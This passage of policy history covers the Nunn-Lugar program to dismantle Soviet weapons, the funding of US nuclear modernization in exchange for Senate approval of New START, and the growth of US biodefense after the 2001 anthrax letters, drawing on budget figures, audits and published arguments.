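By 2009 the program had also helped to eliminate 960 metric tons of chemical weapons. Congress provided $300 million to $400 million a year through 1998 and $475.5 million for 2000. By comparison, the United States spent about $8 billion a year on its own long-range nuclear forces in the mid-1990s. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda*, the program's first seven years cost less than one year of missile defense research.

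The warhead total counts deactivated warheads, which were taken off their missiles and moved to storage. Russia insisted on dismantling the warheads itself, and the United States never verified that it had dismantled any.

Russia also had to destroy many of the missiles, bombers and submarines under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. It had begun before much American help arrived, and the Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia could probably have met the treaty's limits alone. In 1995 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the material impact of the aid delivered so far "has generally been limited". The administration replied that American help made the reductions faster and safer. That is a reasonable claim, but making the reductions faster and safer is a much smaller achievement than the totals suggest.

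The effect was probably greater in the other three republics. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed in 1992 to give up the weapons on their territory but then wavered, partly because of the cost of destroying missiles and bases. After the Clinton administration promised to help pay, all three joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons and sent the warheads to Russia. Kazakhstan was free of them in 1995 and the other two in 1996 (Kozaryn, 1997, *DoD Helps Create Nuclear-Free Nations*). Very little of the money had reached them when they decided, so the promise must have mattered more than the equipment. Ukraine had a further inducement in the security assurances it received from the United States, Britain and Russia in 1994, which Russia broke twenty years later by annexing Crimea.

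START I did not require some of the program's most useful work. The United States moved 600 kilograms of enriched uranium from an insecure site in Kazakhstan to Tennessee. In 1997 it bought 21 nuclear-capable fighter jets from Moldova because it feared another government would. A related Department of Energy program improved security at 50 Russian naval sites, which together held about 4,000 warheads and 60 metric tons of weapons-usable nuclear material. There is no way to know whether these measures prevented a theft.

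### Did the aid pay for new Russian weapons?

Counting the program as defense had helped it pass the Senate, but it also meant that the program competed with American weapons for money. *The Defense Budget for Defense* (Spring, 1995), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that defense money should improve America's own military capabilities and proposed spending it on the B-2 bomber instead. Representative Gerald Solomon made a more serious objection in 1996. If the United States paid to destroy Russia's old missiles, he said, "it is freeing up other money", which Russia could spend on new ones. His amendment to tie the aid to a wide range of Russian policies narrowly failed in the House, by 220 votes to 202.

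Russia was certainly modernizing. It was building a new intercontinental missile, the SS-27, and reportedly working on a huge underground military complex in the Urals. Supporters answered that the United States supplied equipment that Russia could not turn into cash, but a government that receives a free service can spend the money it saves on other things. Their better answer was that Russia gave priority to new missiles and would have left the old ones in place without help.

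That answer is hard to reconcile with the concession that Russia could have met its START limits alone. If Russia would have done so, the aid did free some of its money, but not much. By the beginning of 2001 the United States had spent about $1.06 billion on projects in Russia, or less than $120 million a year, and Russian workers would presumably have done the same jobs for less than American contractors charged. The SS-27 also carried a single warhead. American negotiators had long wanted Russia to replace its large multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones, because they are less suited to a surprise first strike.

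### Complaints that the program did too little

Supporters of the program had the opposite complaint, that the conditions could block work that made Americans safer. For 1999, Congress held up money for chemical and biological projects until the administration either certified that Russia was complying with the relevant agreements or declared the work to be in the national interest. Russia could therefore lose help destroying its chemical weapons because of doubts that it was destroying them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), analysts were still debating the president's power to waive such conditions 15 years after the program began.

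Congress also narrowed the program. It added factory conversion, environmental cleanup and officers' housing in the early 1990s, then banned spending on all three a few years later. Members who opposed the housing said the money could house American veterans. William Perry, then secretary of defense, had argued that some of the new states could not legally disband a missile unit until its retiring officers had somewhere to live.

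Safety advocates and national security hawks differed most clearly over chemical weapons. For safety advocates, the risk of nerve agent poisoning people nearby was reason enough to destroy Russia's stockpile, but the House National Security Committee regarded it as more of an environmental problem than a threat to the United States. Congress refused to fund construction of a destruction plant in its 2000 and 2001 budgets, although the United States later helped Russia build one at Shchuch'ye.

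Many experts also thought the program favored the wrong nuclear danger. Thieves could reach poorly secured plutonium and uranium more easily than warheads, but the Pentagon controlled the budget and preferred to destroy missiles. According to GAO figures for 1992 to 1996, 45 percent of planned spending was for missiles and other delivery vehicles, and 28 percent was for nuclear controls. Russia was partly responsible, because its atomic energy ministry kept Americans out of many sites where it stored nuclear material. In 1996 Nunn, Lugar and Senator Pete Domenici won another $94 million, most of which went to protecting nuclear materials through the Department of Energy. In 2001 a task force for that department called for $30 billion over ten years.

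### Why the two sides stayed close

These were mostly arguments about priorities within a program that both sides supported, in large part because a stolen warhead could kill people in any country. An American hawk and an advocate with no national loyalties both wanted it under guard. In practice, "safe" meant that Moscow had firm control of its weapons, not that it would stop building them. Strengthening that control would have been a strange goal for the Pentagon a few years earlier.

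The researchers also kept some control over the program by taking senior jobs at the Pentagon, a chance few safety advocates have had. Perry, who had led the Stanford group, became secretary of defense in 1994, and Carter ran the program as one of his assistant secretaries.

The program also benefited from having results that were easy to count, in missiles and submarines destroyed. Lugar liked to quote the agency's scorecard, and the rising totals satisfied people who supported the work for very different reasons. Work that couldn't be counted this way was harder to defend. The program helped set up science centers that gave weapons scientists grants to keep them from selling their skills abroad. Auditors found that some recipients might still be working at weapons institutes, and the State Department replied that the grants were meant to supplement the scientists' salaries, not replace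 them. In 2000 GAO told Congress that nobody might ever know how much the aid had reduced the scientists' temptation to sell their skills.

### When Russia withdrew its consent

The program depended on Russia's permission, which was never complete. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* testimony in 2003 reported that Russian ministries had often refused Americans access to important nuclear and biological sites, and that Russia had not always paid its agreed share. In 1992 Russia had been too poor to secure its arsenal alone. Twenty years later it could afford to, and its officials resented an agreement that opened Russian military sites to Americans without giving Russians similar access in the United States. The United States had limited room to compromise because Pentagon contracting rules required recipients to let Americans check the equipment.

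When the umbrella agreement expired in June 2013, the Pentagon's work on Russian missiles, warheads and chemical weapons ended. A narrower arrangement was meant to let the two countries keep cooperating on nuclear materials. After Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2014, some members of the House wanted to stop the remaining work until Russian forces withdrew. Russia acted first, announcing late that year that it would no longer accept American help in securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

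By then much of the program had moved outside the former Soviet Union. Congress had allowed such projects since 2004, when the United States helped Albania destroy chemical weapons. The United States later supported similar work in Libya. After Syria agreed in 2013 to give up its chemical weapons, the United States helped to destroy them outside the country because of its civil war. Biological projects, such as laboratory security and disease surveillance in Africa and Southeast Asia, made up nearly 60 percent of the Pentagon program's budget request for 2016. The National Academy of Sciences warned in 2012 that it was hard to measure progress in this kind of work, or even to show how it made the United States safer.

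## New START and the promise to modernize the arsenal

In 2010 President Obama needed Republican votes in the Senate for New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. To win those votes, he promised to spend about $185 billion over ten years on the American arsenal. Safety advocates and security hawks had both wanted the earlier Nunn-Lugar program. New START was closer to the bargain of 1963, when the Joint Chiefs accepted a test ban in return for more underground tests. The treaty expired in February 2026, but the cost of the arsenal is still rising.

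### What the treaty limited

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed the treaty in Prague on April 8, 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range missiles or assigned to heavy bombers, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments had seven years to meet these limits, and the treaty was to last ten, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016).

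The treaty's cuts were modest. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. It left out stored warheads and short-range weapons, and Russia had about ten times as many short-range weapons as the United States. The whole American stockpile held 5,113 warheads in 2010, as Acton noted in *New START* (2010), a Carnegie Endowment article.

The inspections probably mattered more. START I had expired in December 2009, and no American inspector had visited a Russian missile base since. New START allowed 18 inspections a year instead of 28, but Russia had only 35 sites to inspect, half as many as the Soviet Union once had. Both countries also gave every missile and heavy bomber an identifying number and regularly exchanged data about them. Senator Richard Lugar, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010), recalled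 that Americans had overspent on weapons out of caution because they had poor information about Soviet forces.

Arms control groups wanted the treaty mainly as a first step. In *New START's Nuclear Compromise*, Reif (2011) called it "only the beginning" and hoped for cuts to every type of warhead and a ban on nuclear testing.

### One senator's leverage

Under the two-thirds rule, the treaty needed 67 votes if every senator attended, so Obama had to win over at least nine Republicans. By early August 2010, only Lugar had publicly promised support. Most of the others looked to Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate and a longtime opponent of arms control treaties. Kyl wanted a firmer commitment to modernizing the arsenal. He denied setting a price for his support, but said the commitment might cost up to $10 billion more than Obama had offered, according to The Moscow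 Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010).

President George W. Bush had made far smaller concessions to win Senate approval of a similar treaty. His 2002 agreement with Russia also limited deployed warheads. Although it contained no verification provisions of its own, the Senate approved it 95 to 0, with Kyl voting in favor.

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains the difference with a formal model. In the model, most senators cannot judge whether Russia will honor a treaty, so they consider who supports it. A hawkish president would sign only if the cuts were safe. A dovish president might want to cut weapons even if Russia cheated, so senators learn less from his signature. He therefore needs a hawkish expert in the Senate to endorse the treaty, and he can get that endorsement by offering military spending that the treaty does not restrict.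 If the expert is hawkish enough, other senators will trust the endorsement even when they know what the president offered for it.

Jimmy Carter had nearly paid this premium in 1979 for SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Sam Nunn, later a sponsor of the program to dismantle Soviet weapons, wanted the defense budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent. Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent on December 12, but he withdrew the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month. Hawks may also demand a premium just to hurt a president of the other party. Kreps and colleagues concede that they cannot use their model to distinguish that motive from sincere doubt.

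### The price

Obama began increasing spending before the treaty reached the Senate. In February 2010 he requested $7 billion for the weapons work of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads, up $624 million from the year before. Linton Brooks, who had run the agency under Bush, said he would "have killed for that budget".

In May the administration sent the Senate the treaty and a ten-year plan to spend $80 billion on warheads and the laboratories and factories that support them, and $100 billion on the missiles, submarines and bombers that deliver them. In November, after Republicans gained seats in the midterm elections, it added $5 billion for the warhead complex, with $4.1 billion to come in the first five years. The administration hoped the money would win Kyl's vote, according to Government Executive's *GOP senator* (2011).

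The $100 billion for delivery systems left out some of the most expensive items. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded the nuclear forces, told senators that the money covered upkeep of existing systems and work on a new submarine. It did not cover a new land-based missile, bomber or air-launched cruise missile, which were still under study. *New START and Nuclear Modernization* (Reif, 2010) quoted Chilton in arguing that the plan was adequate because the government did not yet need to decide on those weapons.

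On November 24 Kyl and Bob Corker, a Republican from Tennessee, sent their colleagues a five-page letter about the shortcomings they still saw in the revised plan. Kimball, in *Sen. Kyl Attempts to Kill New START with More Quibbles*, accused the two senators of delaying the treaty to get still more money for weapons laboratories that were already well funded. Kyl withdrew his support that month. The administration left its offer in place, won over Corker instead, and enlisted senior military officers and former Republican officials.

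On December 22 the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. Kyl voted no, but 13 Republicans voted yes. With three senators absent, the treaty needed 65 votes, so it would have failed if seven of those Republicans had voted no.

### A clause that linked the money to the treaty

The Senate attached 14 conditions to its approval, all binding on the president, which appear in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). Under one condition, if Congress provided less money than the ten-year plan required, or if the work cost more than planned, the president had 60 days to report how he would make up the shortfall and how the shortfall would affect the weapons. He also had to explain "whether and why" staying in the treaty was still in the national interest.

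The Washington Times (2010) reported that Lugar, the treaty's leading Republican supporter, had put this requirement in his draft of the resolution. The requirement gave hawks a reason to question American membership whenever the budget fell short, even if Russia was complying with the treaty, though it didn't force anyone to spend money or leave the treaty.

Other conditions required the president to certify that he intended to modernize or replace the bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines. He also had to promise to seek full funding for a plutonium facility at Los Alamos in New Mexico and a uranium plant in Tennessee. Obama signed the certification on February 2, 2011, and the treaty took effect three days later. No condition would have reduced the spending if the treaty ended.

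Treaty advocates had wanted people to be safer from nuclear weapons. In the Senate's conditions, "safety" meant the safety of the weapons themselves and was listed with their "reliability, and performance". The Senate had used the word in the same sense in its 1999 debate over the test ban.

### The quarrel over the promise

Congress caused the first shortfall when it gave the warhead agency $416 million less for 2012 than the $7.6 billion Obama had requested. That cut triggered the reporting requirement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Key Senator May Oppose New Treaties*, the administration's defenders replied that the House of Representatives, not the president, had made the cut.

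In February 2012, the administration asked for less than its plan had promised. Kyl told the Senate that the new five-year figures were $4.3 billion too low, which put the program "right back where we started". In the same speech (Congressional Record, 2012), he described two-year delays to work on two types of warhead and a delay of at least five years to the plutonium facility. He also suggested that Obama was using the deficit as an excuse to shrink the arsenal, according to Heritage Action's *New START's "quid pro quo" Stops* (2012). House Republicans proposed to delay or block the treaty's implementation unless the modernization plan was funded.

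The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended the president's request in *Panetta and Chu* (2012). It acknowledged that the request fell short of the ten-year plan, but cited the secretaries of defense and energy, who called it reasonable and sufficient for military needs. The request was still 5 percent above the 2012 budget. It raised spending on the uranium plant by $180 million, and a House subcommittee had already cut the plutonium facility's funding by a third. A year later, Reif calculated that the administration was seeking nearly $1.5 billion more for warhead programs than Congress had spent in 2010. The missing plutonium facility accounted for most of the remaining gap.

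Kyl was right that Obama had departed from the plan within 14 months, including on a building Obama had specifically promised to support, though the administration was correct that it was still spending much more than before. Kyl had voted against the treaty, so he had given nothing in return for the promise.

Senator Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, who had voted for New START, said in 2012 that he doubted the Senate would have approved it without the modernization money. His vote gives the statement more weight, but he was arguing for that money at the time and had a reason to stress its importance. His account is still the best evidence that the promise won votes.

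### How long each half lasted

The United States and Russia extended the treaty by five years in 2021, so its limits lasted 15 years. Inspections lasted about nine years, until the COVID-19 pandemic stopped them in 2020, and they never resumed. In November 2022, Lewis and Stein asked in *New New START or New Finish?* how inspectors could do their work during the war in Ukraine. The last weapons totals the two governments exchanged date from September 1, 2022.

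Spending on the arsenal has outlasted both. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes spending for Congress, estimates the cost of American nuclear forces every two years:

| Year of estimate | Ten years covered | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017–2026 | $400 billion |
| 2019 | 2019–2028 | $494 billion |
| 2021 | 2021–2030 | $634 billion |
| 2023 | 2023–2032 | $756 billion |
| 2025 | 2025–2034 | $946 billion |

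The Congressional Budget Office's latest estimate, *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), puts the ten-year total at $946 billion, or about $95 billion a year. Obama's 2010 plan averaged less than $19 billion a year, but the newer figure also includes the full cost of operating the forces and an allowance for overruns, and the office does not adjust its totals for inflation. Modernization accounts for $460 billion of the total, according to the Libertarian Institute. The total is probably too low, because it leaves out an 81 percent cost overrun on the Sentinel, a new land-based missile that was not yet in the 2010 plan, as Landay reported for Reuters in April 2025.

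### What limits the arsenals now

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two countries negotiated a new treaty. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned him down. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, writes that Washington never formally answered, which offended the Russians more than a refusal would have. According to Averre's *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026), Trump said he wanted "a better agreement" that included China.

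Shortly after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By December the United States and Russia had still not begun negotiations. Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

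That leaves Russia's promise to stay within the old limits for as long as the United States does. Satellites can track missiles and bombers well enough to check part of that promise, but they can't show how many warheads each missile carries. In the last official figures, the United States had 659 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 540, both under the old limit of 700. Lewis expects China's growing arsenal to push the United States to load more warheads onto the missiles it already has, and then to build more missiles, with Russia following.

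### Would modernization have come anyway?

On the harsher reading of this history, safety advocates accepted a lasting weapons program in exchange for a temporary limit. The limit is gone, but the government is still paying for new weapons. Kreps and colleagues argue that, in general, spending outside a treaty partly offsets the cuts within it, so the real reduction in military effort may be smaller than it looks.

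A more favorable reading of the deal is that modernization would have happened anyway. Obama requested his first increase two months before he signed the treaty. According to Lugar, a consensus had formed by the end of the Bush administration that years of underfunding had put the weapons complex at risk. The sharp increases after 2017 came under presidents who had no nuclear treaty to get through the Senate. If the larger program was inevitable, the treaty cost little more than the $5 billion added in November 2010, and it provided 15 years of limits and about nine years of inspections.

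Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to two Republican presidents, and Jake Garn, a former Republican senator, took a position between these two. They argued in The Washington Times (2010) that the country would face the same decisions about its arsenal with or without a treaty. But the treaty let each party accept the other's priority. Democrats who seldom supported nuclear weapons could commit to modernizing them, and Republicans who seldom supported arms control could vote for ratification. They warned that if the Senate rejected the treaty, the country might not get modernization either. Acton similarly thought that Congress was unlikely to keep funding modernization without ratification.

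All three were trying to persuade Republicans to vote yes, so they had reason to exaggerate. Still, Congress had cut several of Bush's warhead programs, and Obama got more money for the same laboratories. The treaty probably made modernization happen sooner and made Democrats less likely to fight it. It accounts for much less of the $946 billion, because the most expensive decisions came later.

The bargain's terms favored the hawks more than its size did. A shortfall in modernization funding would put the treaty in question, but no clause put the funding in question if the treaty ended. Safety advocates would have struggled to get such a clause because they needed Republican votes and Kyl was willing to do without the treaty.

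## US biodefense after the 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two US senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed 5, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Congress quickly raised spending on *biodefense*, the protection of people against biological weapons, to several times its earlier level. Unlike supporters of New START, who had to promise money to security hawks, public health experts received money from them, but they lost some of their say over which diseases got priority.

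### Warnings in the 1990s

In 1988 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, reported that American public health had fallen into "disarray". Many local health departments had old laboratories and nobody on call at night. Appeals to fix these problems to better control ordinary diseases brought in little money.

Bioterrorism gave the experts a stronger argument. D. A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded a center for civilian biodefense at Johns Hopkins University in 1998. He and his colleagues pointed out that a biological attack would at first look like a natural outbreak. Doctors would notice it before soldiers or police, and health departments would have to trace it. The nurses and laboratories needed to respond to an attack could therefore deal with influenza or tuberculosis the rest of the time.

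The experts also feared an attack. A defector had described the Soviet Union's secret weapons program, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo. In June 2001 the Hopkins center and its partners ran an exercise called Dark Winter, in which former officials responded to a simulated smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, who had sponsored the program to dismantle Soviet weapons, played the president. Within two weeks of game time the disease had reached 25 states and the players were running out of vaccine.

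Some public health specialists disliked the strategy. Hillel Cohen, Robert Gould and Victor Sidel warned in 1999 that bioterrorism programs would draw resources away from diseases that were already killing people, and would tie health workers too closely to the military.

### What the money bought

No official account tracks total biodefense spending, so researchers have had to add it up from agency budgets. The table's figures through 2005 come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007), and the later figures come from Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013). The table excludes the Department of Defense for all years because the two sources count military programs differently.

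| Fiscal year | Billions of dollars | Fiscal year | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.6 | 2008 | 4.9 |
| 2002 | 3.9 | 2009 | 7.5 |
| 2003 | 4.6 | 2010 | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.0 | 2011 | 4.9 |
| 2005 | 8.2 | 2012 | 4.6 |
| 2006 | 5.3 | 2013 (estimate) | 4.7 |
| 2007 | 4.9 | 2014 (request) | 5.5 |

The peaks in 2004, 2005 and 2009 come mostly from Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion fund for buying drugs and vaccines against biological and other unconventional weapons. Few hospitals would order an anthrax antitoxin, so companies had no reason to develop one unless the government promised to buy it. By the mid-2010s BioShield had added 11 new products to the national stockpile, according to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*. The White House (2002) also planned to stockpile enough antibiotics by the end of that fiscal year to treat 20 million people for anthrax, plague or tularemia.

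The experts of the 1990s had most wanted stronger health departments, and at first they got them. President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill in January 2002, and $1.1 billion of it went to preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories hired staff, bought equipment and began to operate around the clock, but that the surge in state and local laboratory spending was brief. In the 2014 budget request, the main federal preparedness grants to states were 30 percent below their 2002 level, and a program for hospitals was 46 percent below its 2006 level.

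By Sell and Watson's count, the government spent or requested $78.8 billion for civilian biodefense from 2001 to 2014, including civilian programs at the Pentagon. Of that, $64.9 billion was for programs that also had other goals, such as hospital readiness or basic research on infection. This supports Henderson's side of the argument, but the category is broad. A program needed only one major element of biodefense and some wider aim to qualify, and the figures do not separate its spending on the two.

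Much less money went to preventing governments and terrorists from acquiring biological weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimated that prevention accounted for less than 2 percent of all federal spending related to biological weapons since 2001, including military programs.

By 2017 the priorities had broadened. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimated that about 13 percent of a $12.9 billion health security budget was for bioterrorism and another 10 percent for pandemic influenza and emerging diseases. It called for a dedicated White House leader for this work. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* still urged the president to restore biodefense capacity in the White House.

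### The microbiologists' letter

NIAID, which is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), received about $1.5 billion in new biodefense money in 2003. In March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists told the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, in an open letter in *Science* that the money had distorted their field. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had organized the letter. It compared the number of NIAID grants in two periods:

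| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed bioweapon agents | 33 | 497 |
| Harmless bacteria used as laboratory models | 490 | 289 |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 |

The signers called this shift toward rare diseases "a misdirection of NIH priorities" and a crisis for microbiology. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 NIH scientists then made similar criticisms, and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers.

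In its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), NIAID replied that its critics had counted grants approved by only four review panels, while 30 panels were reviewing work on bacterial physiology by 2004. The second of the two periods they compared was also eight months shorter than the first. Across the institute, grants outside biodefense had risen from 2,448 in 1996 to 3,478 in 2003 before slipping to an estimated 3,280 in 2005. The budget for those grants had kept growing, and spending on tuberculosis research had doubled since 2000, partly because biodefense money paid for work on drug-resistant strains.

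Adjusting for the shorter period reduces the fall in grants for model bacteria from 41 percent to about 32 percent, so it explains only part of the decline. The missing panels are a more serious flaw, because grants may have moved to them. NIAID's figures show that biodefense grants rose from 95 in 2001 to an estimated 887 in 2005, while the number of other grants hardly changed. These figures make a general collapse of ordinary research very unlikely, but they do not show how basic research on harmless bacteria fared.

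NIAID's best reply was that the administration had already decided to spend the $1.5 billion on biodefense, and the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security would have received it if NIH had not. The microbiologists therefore could not have had the money for the diseases they thought most important. At NIAID, scientific panels at least helped set the research agenda, and they included influenza and food poisoning among the priorities.

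### The smallpox campaign

Health experts had less control over smallpox vaccination. The disease no longer existed in nature, but officials feared that Iraq or terrorists might have the virus. In June 2002 the government's vaccine advisers recommended vaccinating perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 people who would respond to a first case. By October they had agreed to vaccinating about 500,000 people. In December, according to *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, the Bush administration announced a plan to vaccinate about 10 million health, emergency, police and military personnel before offering the vaccine to the public.

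The military vaccinated more than 450,000 people against smallpox within about six months. Civilian health workers could refuse, and most did. About 39,000, or 8 percent of the first target, had accepted by the end of 2003. The vaccine contains a live virus related to smallpox and has always caused some serious reactions. Doctors reported 100 serious events among the civilians, including 21 cases of heart inflammation, which few had expected. Three people died, though investigators did not establish that the vaccine had killed them. Congress did not pass a compensation plan for injured volunteers until April 2003, after most health workers had decided whether to be vaccinated.

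Local health officials reported taking staff away from tuberculosis control, childhood vaccination and even other bioterrorism planning to run the campaign. American inspectors found no smallpox weapons in Iraq, and in 2005 an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the government had never clearly explained why so many people needed the vaccine. The committee also found that something, presumably pressure from higher up, had kept the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from speaking with its usual scientific authority.

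The campaign left the country with detailed plans for mass vaccination and twice as many vaccinated civilian responders as the advisers had first recommended. It therefore succeeded by the original medical standard, but pursuing the larger target took people away from the departments that the experts had hoped to rebuild.

### Dangers from defensive work

Researchers need dangerous microbes to test vaccines and detectors. They handle the most dangerous ones in high-containment laboratories, which have sealed rooms, filtered air and, at the highest level, full-body protective suits. From 2002 to 2004 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) funded two national and nine regional laboratories of this kind. Universities, companies and other agencies built more.

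GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the number of biosafety level 4 laboratories, the highest level, rose from 5 before the 2001 attacks to 15 by 2007, including some not yet in use. Registered level 3 laboratories increased from 415 in 2004 to 1,495 in 2010. Each federal agency had judged only its own projects, and GAO reported in 2007, 2009 and 2013 that none was responsible for knowing how many laboratories the country had, how many it needed or what combined risk they posed.

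More people now had access to the microbes, and even experienced institutions made mistakes. In 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that an Army laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for more than a decade to laboratories that expected dead spores. Still, more laboratories do not necessarily mean more accidents, since a modern building may replace an unsafe one.

The anthrax letters, which justified the expansion of US biodefense, may have come from within the field. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had prepared and mailed them alone. Investigators suggested that he had wanted to save his work on an anthrax vaccine, which was in trouble. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

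The case against Ivins never went to trial, and his lawyer maintained that he was innocent. The FBI relied partly on genetic evidence that the spores in the letters shared several rare mutations with spores in a flask under Ivins's control. In 2011, a National Academies committee reviewed this evidence and found it consistent with the spores in the letters having come from the flask, but concluded that science alone could not prove where they came from. The FBI replied that it had never relied on science alone. It also had records of Ivins's late nights in the laboratory and of his misleading answers to investigators. The committee had not examined those records, so its report weakened the case against Ivins but did not clear him.

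International inspections might have reassured other countries about this work. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Negotiators had spent six years on a protocol that would have required governments to declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits to them. In July 2001, two months before the letters, the Bush administration rejected the protocol. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden program, since a small vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. They also argued that visits would expose biodefense work and commercial secrets.

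The first argument was strong, but the second shows that defense and arms control had begun to conflict. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials called the work defensive and legal, but the United States would have been suspicious of the same projects in Russia or Iran. Biodefense grew after the letters, which gave American agencies more to keep from inspectors, though the letters did not cause the rejection of the protocol.

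### Later epidemics

Biodefense money helped in several outbreaks that had nothing to do with terrorism. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the stockpile sent antiviral drugs and about 85 million N95 respirators around the country. A smallpox vaccine developed with federal biodefense money protected people against mpox, a related disease, during the 2022 outbreak, though the United States had few doses ready when it began. According to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a biodefense agency that Congress created in 2006, awarded $959 million for new antibiotics between 2010 and 2019.

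COVID-19 was the largest test of US biodefense after 2001. Coronavirus research at NIAID, which had counted the SARS virus among its biodefense priorities, helped scientists design vaccines within days of seeing the new virus's genome. BARDA then paid for much of their development and manufacture. Without the institutions built after 2001, the vaccines would probably have taken longer.

The stockpile did much worse. In early 2020 it held roughly 12 million usable N95 respirators, while health officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year. The government had never fully replaced those it gave out in 2009. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade, the government spent nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget of about $500 million on anthrax vaccines from a single company. Respirators would have been useful against almost any airborne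 disease, but the vaccine company depended on government orders and lobbied hard to keep them, much like the bootleggers in Yandle's theory.

Health departments had also weakened again. The Associated Press and Kaiser Health News found in 2020 that state and local agencies had lost at least 38,000 jobs since the 2008 recession. Most of those cuts came from state and local budgets, which federal biodefense officials did not control, but twenty years of warnings about bioterrorism had not brought the steady funding that Henderson's generation wanted.

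### New rules for dangerous experiments

In *gain-of-function research*, scientists alter a microbe so that it gains some ability, such as spreading more easily. They hope to learn how it might evolve and to prepare vaccines. In 2011, two NIAID-funded teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and critics feared that an accident with such a virus could start a pandemic.

The Obama administration paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014. The first Trump administration allowed it again in 2017 if a panel at the health department reviewed the riskiest proposals. NIH helped fund experiments on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but the panel never reviewed them, according to Britschgi's *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (2025). A stricter Biden policy was due to take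 effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump ordered his administration to revise or replace it.

Trump's order brought together scientists who wanted to prevent laboratory accidents anywhere and political partners who blamed China for COVID-19. Ebright, twenty years after his letter to Zerhouni, called the order a "major step". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter oversight, supported it cautiously, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and NIH director Jay Bhattacharya both held that research in Wuhan had created the virus, a question scientists still debate. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), opens with the danger to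 "the lives of American citizens" and cuts off money for risky research in "countries of concern" such as China.

The first results disappointed both supporters and opponents. In July 2025 NIH suspended about 40 projects, almost none of which involved viruses. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and that doctors can usually cure. Ebright accused NIH's virology staff of having "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their riskiest grants, and said dozens of experiments on SARS, MERS and bird flu should have stopped. In a letter, 40 organizations led by the American Society for Microbiology complained that the suspensions would slow work on treatments and diagnostic tests (ASM 2025).

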